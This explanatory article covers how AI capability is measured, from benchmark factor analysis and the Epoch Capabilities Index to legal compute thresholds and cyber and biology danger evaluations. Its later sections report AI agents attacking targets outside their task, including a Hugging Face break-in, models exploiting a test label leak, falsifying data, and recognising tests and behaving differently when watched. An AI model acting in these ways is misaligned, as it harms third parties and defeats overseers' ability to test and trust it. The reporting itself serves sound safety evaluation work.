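METR's time horizon is a single number, but it is only weak evidence of how well AI does work other than computer tasks. Anyone who claims that machines have surpassed people, or that one model has surpassed another, has to decide how to judge a system that is better at some things and worse at others.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine Wired, argued in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has too many dimensions to be ranked on a single scale, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than anyone, but neither is smarter than a person overall.

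Current models are uneven too. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that AI seemed to struggle to learn from experience when playing a complicated board game. The business professor Ethan Mollick calls a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, "jagged AGI", according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Competing models also have different strengths. In Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, Astra led on five of nine tests, including ARC-AGI-2 (95% to 90%), and Fable led on the other four, including a collection of very hard academic questions (65% to 57%).

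Kelly's argument works for a pair like this, because the ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets. It fails when one system is better at everything, because that system ranks first under any weights. Astra and Fable 5.1 both beat GPT-4 at practically everything, so the order between generations is clear even if the order within one isn't. The argument that AI is dangerous also doesn't require machines to be best at everything, since a machine that could outplan and outwit people would be no safer if some animals were better than it at unrelated tasks.

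### A common factor among language models

How often rankings conflict depends on how strongly different abilities correlate, which researchers can measure. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a general ability explained this. His work led to factor analysis, which researchers use to find a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce the correlations between tests. A test's loading is its correlation with a factor.

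*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied this method to 156 language models and 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so it explained at least 58% of the variation on each. The researchers kept only one factor because a second was no stronger than one produced by random data of the same size.

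Other studies also find a strong first factor, but they disagree about whether one factor is enough. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 12 tests of 591 language models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Their general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, but a statistical model with only that factor fitted the data poorly, so they added a narrower one for knowledge and reading. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first factor accounted for almost 70% of the variation, but up to three factors could be distinguished from chance, and the researchers used three for their predictions. An earlier study of 29 language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), also found three factors, which roughly correspond to comprehension, reasoning and predicting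 the next word.

### Why the scores rise together

A common factor shows that scores rise and fall together, but not why. Models differ enormously in size and training compute, and a company that builds a bigger model usually improves it at nearly everything. Consider six invented models:

| Model | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Small A | 10 | 30 |
| Small B | 20 | 20 |
| Small C | 30 | 10 |
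| Large A | 70 | 90 |
| Large B | 80 | 80 |
| Large C | 90 | 70 |

Among models of the same size, those that are better at mathematics are worse at translation. Yet across all six models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.86, and a single component accounts for 93% of the variation. This is because the models differ in size, but a researcher who saw only the 93% might conclude that both scores depend on a single ability.

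Real models show some signs of this. Ilić and Gignac found that general ability rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, with diminishing returns. They left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or learned achievement. Time causes a similar problem. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that early and late models were tested on different benchmarks, so a factor analysis has to separate general progress over the years from the structure of ability.

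Shared training data could have the same effect. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the models are not independent in the way that pupils from different families are. Training on more of that text teaches a model more chemistry, law and French at once.

A common factor doesn't require a common cause such as size. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern can arise when each test draws on many small, separate abilities and the tests overlap in the abilities they use. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, apply similar reasoning to AI and see no need to assume a single faculty called intelligence. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which uses factor analysis on language models, likewise describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive.

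While companies keep improving all abilities at once, one number will predict most test scores, whatever causes the scores to correlate. But if a company trains a model specifically to hack, its hacking ability could rise without the rest, and past correlations would be a poor guide for forecasting.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known attempt to measure AI capability with a single number is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI developed it because no single benchmark covers a wide enough range of difficulty. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 92% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems, while most models then would have scored about zero on FrontierMath.

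*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which links tests through the models that took several of them. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the second is harder, and a model that took only the second should get credit for its difficulty. Google DeepMind paid for the paper and two of its researchers were coauthors, but Epoch AI owns the index. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

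The formula resembles item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D))$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

Suppose a model improves from 140 to 155 and takes two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.15:

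| Benchmark | Difficulty | Expected score at 140 | Expected score at 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 120 | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Hard | 155 | 9.5% | 50% |

The same 15 points add about 4 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 40 on the hard one. In both cases the ratio of right answers to wrong ones is multiplied by about 9.5, so the formula treats the two improvements as equal. Real models have shown a similar result. In Epoch AI's data from 2025, one version of o1 was 15 points above GPT-4 and scored 73% on a practice exam for an American mathematics competition, compared with GPT-4's 1%.

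The slope matters as well. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on the benchmark with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on the one with a slope of 0.08.

### Points have a meaning, percentages don't

Only the difference between $C$ and $D$ enters the formula, so adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Doubling them all and halving the slopes would not change any either. Epoch AI therefore has to choose the scale's zero and the size of a point, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

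Ho and colleagues had used a different convention, with zero at the difficulty of an older benchmark. On their scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which would make GPT-5 66% "more capable". On the current scale the two models score about 126 and 150, a difference of 19%. These percentages depend on the choice of scale, so neither measures how much more capable GPT-5 is. A rise of 15 points on the current scale is meaningful because it is three quarters of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and that fraction is the same in any unit.

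Epoch AI's figures for some leading models are:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

From GPT-5 to Astra, the index rose about 16 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. If that still holds, 16 points a year corresponds to a doubling about every four months. The figures shift a little between editions because Epoch AI recalculates every model's score whenever new results arrive. In the 2025 data, o1 scored just under 141.

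The models released since then again lead on different tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a programming test, ahead of Astra at 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%, but that Gemini led on a test of business tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and claimed that it led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, so the comparison is inexact.

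### Has progress sped up?

Measuring acceleration requires a scale with equal intervals, which the ECI is meant to provide. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 units a year on their scale until April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards, nearly twice as much. Kwa and colleagues had noticed a similar change in METR's time horizon, which supports the result.

When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so they recommend it as a prompt for further investigation. Anthropic looks for acceleration in a similar way with its own version of the index, which METR used in its study of the company. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so outsiders can't easily check it for false alarms.

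The other reason is that the equal intervals come from an assumption. Epoch AI assumes that scores follow the same S-shaped (logistic) curve on every benchmark, whether it tests chess puzzles or chemistry. Someone could compress the upper part of the scale, change the shape of the curves to match, and predict the same scores. Progress that had seemed to accelerate might then look steady. The logistic curve is a sensible default, and Ho and colleagues also tried relaxing that assumption. But we can't tell from benchmark scores alone whether a point at 160 is the same size as a point at 130.

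### What the single number hides

Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model, but their number predicts a good deal. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The index also tracked METR's time horizon better than most individual benchmarks did.

Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test of recognising places from pictures, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had earlier found a similar second component, which he called "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are strong at code and weak at vision and mathematics. Smaller models can be even more uneven. In Epoch AI's data, Falcon-40B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B both have an index of about 104, but Falcon scored 25% on GSM8K and Qwen scored 66%.

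Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field. The general ECI would be unlikely to reveal the skill of a model trained mainly to break into computers, because it includes almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber index with 34 additional benchmarks, alongside indexes for mathematics and software. These can show that a model is unusually good at hacking for its general level, but not whether hacking ability has grown faster than other abilities, because Epoch AI scales all the indexes to rise at the same overall pace.

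The index also has the weighting problem that affected Liu and Shi's total. Although nobody sets the weights by hand, they depend on which benchmarks people choose to include. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though every model's answers would be the same.

Revisions to a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, showed in September 2026 how much such choices matter. At the start of the month, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had measured. Astra then scored 61. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes how the company revised the index twice within about a week, which changed the scores to 57 and 55 and then to a tie at 53, although neither model had changed. The company had good reasons for the revisions, which included removing a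 saturated test and raising the share of private questions from 20% to 45%, and the newer ranking may well be fairer. But a five-point lead that disappears when the tests change is weak evidence that one model is more capable than the other.

### Ten abilities and a definition of AGI

One alternative is to report the abilities separately. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a large group of coauthors did this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult at cognitive tasks. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis. Each of the ten areas is worth 10 points:

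| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The separate rows are the most useful part because they show that GPT-5 had reached the target in mathematics but couldn't store a new memory, so it had to start afresh in each conversation. The total of 57% doesn't measure how much of the work towards AGI is done. Most of the work could still remain if the other areas are harder than the first ones, or much less if one new method solves memory.

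Equal weighting is also a choice, and it makes speed as important as reasoning. Adding the scores lets strength in one area make up for having nothing in another, which doesn't work in a job that needs both. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because at least one of its scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% overall but no long-term memory would still have a serious handicap. They also warn that developers can hide a gap with workarounds, such as giving a model with poor long-term memory a huge amount of text to reread. Whether that counts as memory is the same kind of question as whether Astra's adapter counted as part of Astra.

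A critic could also ask why abilities that psychologists found in people should be the right ones for machines. The defence is that people are the only known example of general intelligence, so they are a natural place to start. This is reasonable for a definition that compares AI with an educated adult, but weaker for methods that also borrow the correlations between people's test scores. *M3GIA* (2024), a multilingual benchmark, for example, tested 80 people in each language and used results from 60 of them to build the factor model behind its general score. A machine could be perfect at mathematics and unable to form memories, a combination found in no healthy adult, so a formula that fits people may combine a machine's scores badly.

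Like Liu and Shi's scale, this one has a ceiling, so a superintelligence and a well-read graduate could both score 100%.

### Rating what each task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rate questions on 18 scales before they rate models. The scales include the attention, quantitative reasoning and scientific knowledge that a question requires, and each runs from 0 to 5 or more. They used GPT-4o to apply the written scales to more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

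A profile of separate abilities can explain a model's failures. A model may miss a physics question because it doesn't know the physics or because the reasoning is too long for it, and an overall score can't distinguish the two. Rating the abilities each question requires also shows when a benchmark's name is misleading, for example when a supposed test of logic requires specialist knowledge.

The profiles can also be used to predict whether a model will get a particular new question right. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is hard to judge alone, since always predicting success for a model that gets 70% of questions right would be correct 70% of the time. The better evidence is that the method beat predictors based on the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks not used to fit it. A single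 overall score can't be used for such predictions, because it gives no basis for expecting a model to pass one question and fail another.

The main weakness is that a language model does the rating. If the model misses something that makes a question hard, the profile will miss it too, although the model's ratings agreed well with people's on a sample. Most of the evidence for the method also comes from exam-style questions. Nobody has shown that it can predict whether an agent will complete a week of work, where one mistake may spoil everything that follows. If it could, it would be valuable for judging danger, because experts could rate the steps of an attack and check whether a model had the abilities for each one without having it attempt the attack.

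### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues want to drop the idea of measuring intelligence altogether. They object to two common assumptions: that a fixed set of tasks can stand for intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property behind the scores. They would keep only the aim that a system should do well across many tasks. In their notation, the generality of a model $M$ is its average performance $f_M(t)$ over tasks $t$ drawn from a distribution $Q$:

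$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

The evidence is that models' results on ARC-AGI differ from their results on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Both this finding and the studies that found a strong common factor can be right, because differences in emphasis matter more among a few leading models of similar strength. The large models in the invented example, for instance, differ only in whether they are stronger in mathematics or translation.

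People who are good at one task are often good at others, which can be taken as evidence that intelligence is real. One reply is that overlap between the tasks can explain these correlations, so assuming a hidden faculty adds nothing to an evaluation. That is fair if the aim is to describe how well a model performs today. But predicting performance on a new task requires some link between old tasks and new ones, and a common factor can provide that link whatever its cause.

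Their proposal also brings back the problem of weights, since somebody has to choose $Q$. A model that writes good reports will look general if $Q$ is mostly office work, while another model may look general if $Q$ is mostly laboratory work. They argue that this is an advantage, because evaluators can change the mix as people use AI for new things. But changing the mix makes scores from different years harder to compare.

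They add a second measure of generality, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had introduced in 2021. It is the inverse of how widely a system's successes spread over tasks of different difficulty, so a system that solves all the easy tasks and no harder ones counts as more general than one with scattered successes. Used alone, this measure can rank a weaker system above a stronger one. If one system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and another solves every task up to difficulty 10, the published formula gives the weaker system a generality of 0.31 and the stronger one only 0.11, because the stronger system's successes cover a wider range. Evaluators would therefore have to report how difficult a task each system can solve as well as its generality.

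## Thresholds for danger in laws and company policies

A law or company policy that ties a duty to a number must state exactly where the duty begins. The 2023 pause letter gave no exact threshold, because "more powerful than GPT-4" has no unit of measurement. Since then, lawmakers have mostly defined thresholds by training compute, while AI companies have defined theirs by dangerous abilities.

### Training compute in law

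The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this group if technical evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities". Because there is no agreed test for these capabilities, the Act also sets a threshold based on training compute. Regulators presume that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has them, though a developer can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

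In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California and New York later used the same figure in their own laws. A company with 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach $10^{25}$ operations in about 29 days and $10^{26}$ in about 290.

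Lawmakers had good practical reasons to choose compute. It is easy to count before training, it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of intelligence, and only well-funded developers use enough to reach the thresholds. More compute had also reliably produced better models, so it gave some indication of capability.

But the compute needed to reach a given capability changes over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. After three years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations using only about $4 \times 10^{23}$, far below the European threshold. GPT-4, trained with an estimated $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, would still be above the threshold, although much better models have long since replaced it.

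Ranking models by training compute can put even two models from the same company in the wrong order. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI seems to have focused more on training a smaller model to reason. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses while working on a task. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that giving agents more of this compute changes how difficult a task they can solve.

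The AI Act allows for some of these problems. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes the figure as an initial threshold that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with benchmarks. Keeping up with better algorithms would mean lowering the threshold, which would bring in more and more small developers.

Compute is easier to defend as a filter than as a measure of danger. If a company that crosses the threshold only has to test its model and report the results, a false alarm does little harm. The filter still misses a small model with one very dangerous skill, and someone has to interpret the tests.

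### What the companies count as dangerous

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the abilities that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. Anthropic's current levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2.

| Level | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats |
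| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a person |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Give specific, usable information about known weapons that may save even experts time |
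| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs for a new weapon |

These descriptions relate much more directly to harm than a FLOP count does, but they are harder to apply. "Meaningful", "many" and "well-protected" have no natural cut-off points, so the companies choose tests to stand in for them and then judge the results.

On 7 August, for example, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the level, the first of its models to do so. It began releasing Astra two days later but kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

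The most easily quoted evidence, Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, was also the weakest. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra's training data may have included some of these flaws. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the intended flaw, so it recalled a different one from 2024 and used that. OpenAI then collected 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra clearly beat the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and also used two previously unreported flaws.

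OpenAI's experts next had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, without suggesting how. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that copy turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

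Whether this amounts to "many" well-protected systems is a matter of judgement. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, had Astra attempt 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with Sol's 34, and its targets included browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have argued for rating Astra "High", but it chose the more cautious label.

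In biology, OpenAI does publish numbers to compare scores with. It bases them on how well experts do on the same questions:

| Test for the High level | Expert-based threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
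| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The table includes the last column because Astra refuses some dangerous questions that it may be able to answer. The multiple-choice test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals. Astra passes the threshold on this test if the refusals count as correct, but not if they count as wrong. OpenAI uses the higher score as a cautious upper bound and treats Astra as High.

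Astra stayed below OpenAI's thresholds on all four tests for the Critical level in biology. OpenAI set these thresholds mostly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them is difficult. One older test, which OpenAI was about to retire, had a more basic fault. Some early versions of Astra worked out from a label containing "single_true" that only one of the five proteins in each task was correct, which the model wasn't supposed to know.

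### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI's phrase of 7 August reflects the fact that a success is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a failure is of what it can't. One break-in shows that a model is capable of it under those conditions, but a failure may only mean that the model had poor tools, too little time or too few attempts. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and no one can be sure it is complete. OpenAI therefore describes its test results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

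Even with perfect tools, a few failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who could keep trying would need about four attempts on average to succeed.

Success isn't always conclusive either. Astra recalled the flaw from 2024, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Finding new flaws in real software is more convincing evidence, because there is no published answer to recall.

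Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a developer must add safeguards unless there is good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. This is sensible if missing a danger does far more harm than a false alarm. But false alarms do some harm too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. As models score near the maximum on the tests, a company can also rule out less, so the label is less useful for distinguishing one model from the next.

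Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 says the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, so it applied them. Notes on the later Claude Mythos Preview, in *Section 2*, report that the model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, and that Anthropic now gives less weight to yes-or-no thresholds and more to an overall assessment of risk.

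Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached the CB-2 threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this conclusion depends mostly on exercises run by people, in which the model failed to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance. Such exercises are closer to a real weapons project than multiple-choice questions are. But the argument relies on the model's failures, so it is only as strong as the testers' attempts to draw out the model's abilities.

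Anthropic sometimes compares models instead. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues in part that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This saves work and is usually reasonable, but a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task.

Anthropic releases the same model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for the two describes extra safeguards in Fable that stop it from doing certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Both have the same underlying capability, but the risk to the public depends on who gets which version.

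### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

AISI built a test called The Last Ones to see whether a model could carry out a whole cyberattack rather than solve isolated puzzles. It simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in from outside.
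2. It explores the network, looks for weak points and steals login details.
3. It moves from one computer to another, taking programs apart where necessary to find a way forward.
4. It reaches a protected database and copies the sensitive data.

The full path has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

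AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first full completion. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, as described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The average for GPT-5.5 comes from a chart in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which covers an earlier round of testing.

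| Model | Completed attacks | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | None | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | About 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Most capable US models by July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. The difference between zero and several successes is more informative, because it shows that a model can finish an attack that none could finish before April 2026.

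Small gains in reliability may also look like large jumps on this test. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that got each step right 93% of the time would finish about 10% of its attempts, while one at 98.4% would finish about 60%. This is only an illustration, because the real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry some of them. When a model gets stuck, the result doesn't show why. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the model may lack the skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

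The network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had deliberately built in a path to the database. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. Many such networks exist, so the result is still worrying, but it doesn't show how a model would do against a well-defended bank.

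The amount of harm also depends on who has access. Companies can monitor models that run on their own computers and ban users who misuse them. Anyone can download open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and their developers can't withdraw them later. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A full attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so money is hardly an obstacle. AISI estimated that open models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, which gives defenders that long to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same controls.

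### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model's correct answers on a biology test don't show that a beginner could use them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 that tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Some could use the internet and AI models, while the others had only the internet. Both groups attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic code.

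Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices complete the whole workflow. But a rough 95% confidence interval based on these counts runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it.

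On the individual tasks, people with AI did better on four of the five, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. That difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but it's also possible that it gave none.

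This trial is better evidence about harm than a question-and-answer test because it measures what people do with a model's help. But it covers only some of the steps needed for an attack. A person who produced a virus would still have to obtain the right materials, make enough of it and release it without getting caught. The volunteers were also novices, so the result doesn't apply to Anthropic's CB-2 level, which concerns well-resourced teams. The models are from mid-2025, and later ones may give better advice. People may also have become better at using it.

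The trial is nevertheless a reason not to treat a test score as a measure of danger. Astra scored 55.8% on the virology questions, while 36 human experts averaged 22.1%, but this does not establish that anyone with Astra now has better help than an expert could give. OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change its decision to treat Astra as High.

Bengio and more than 100 other experts call this problem an "evaluation gap" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. A virology score may overstate how much a model would help a novice, while a short cyber test may understate what an attacker with more money and better tools could do with it.

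### When the model knows it is a test

The *International AI Safety Report* also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. Better questions alone can't solve this problem, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it, which makes the results poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for signs of deception in Astra's written reasoning. At the second-highest effort setting, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. In one experiment, Astra falsified data far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, in 17 of 10,000 runs compared with 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's real tendencies, because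 Astra often recognised the tests and the testing period was short.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, testers will measure a rate of 1%, which is too low but still alarming. If it recognises 99% of them, they will measure 0.02% and may think the model is safe. The error grows with the share of tests the model recognises, and its written reasoning may not show every case in which it recognised one.

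OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by using real work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn in a simulated workspace. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the cases where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better, although either model may have recognised a test without writing that down.

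Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult cyber exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. All the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility. If it attacked only because it correctly believed that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real situations. But AISI points out that other models have wrongly described a real environment as partly simulated before doing something they shouldn't.

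Evaluation awareness mainly threatens tests of propensity, but it matters for tests of capability too. A model that did badly on purpose could score below a threshold it should have crossed. This strengthens the case for treating a model's failures on capability tests as inconclusive.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents' task was to attack the targets in the evaluation, and no one had told them to attack an outside company.

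OpenAI already knew that its models were good at hacking and had treated them as High in cybersecurity since February. But those ratings described what the models could do, not how often they would go beyond a task when it proved difficult. The agents that attacked a real company were below Critical, the level OpenAI later gave Astra, because Astra took no part in the incident and no earlier model had that rating. Capability level alone would therefore have been a poor guide to which model needed closer watching.

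OpenAI has since tried to measure that tendency. It took the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and placed a vulnerable, off-limits system nearby. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to get into that system in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Because OpenAI designed the test after the incident, it mostly shows whether a model would repeat a known failure. Astra did attack targets outside its task in AISI's later exercises, which shows how much such a result can depend on the situation.

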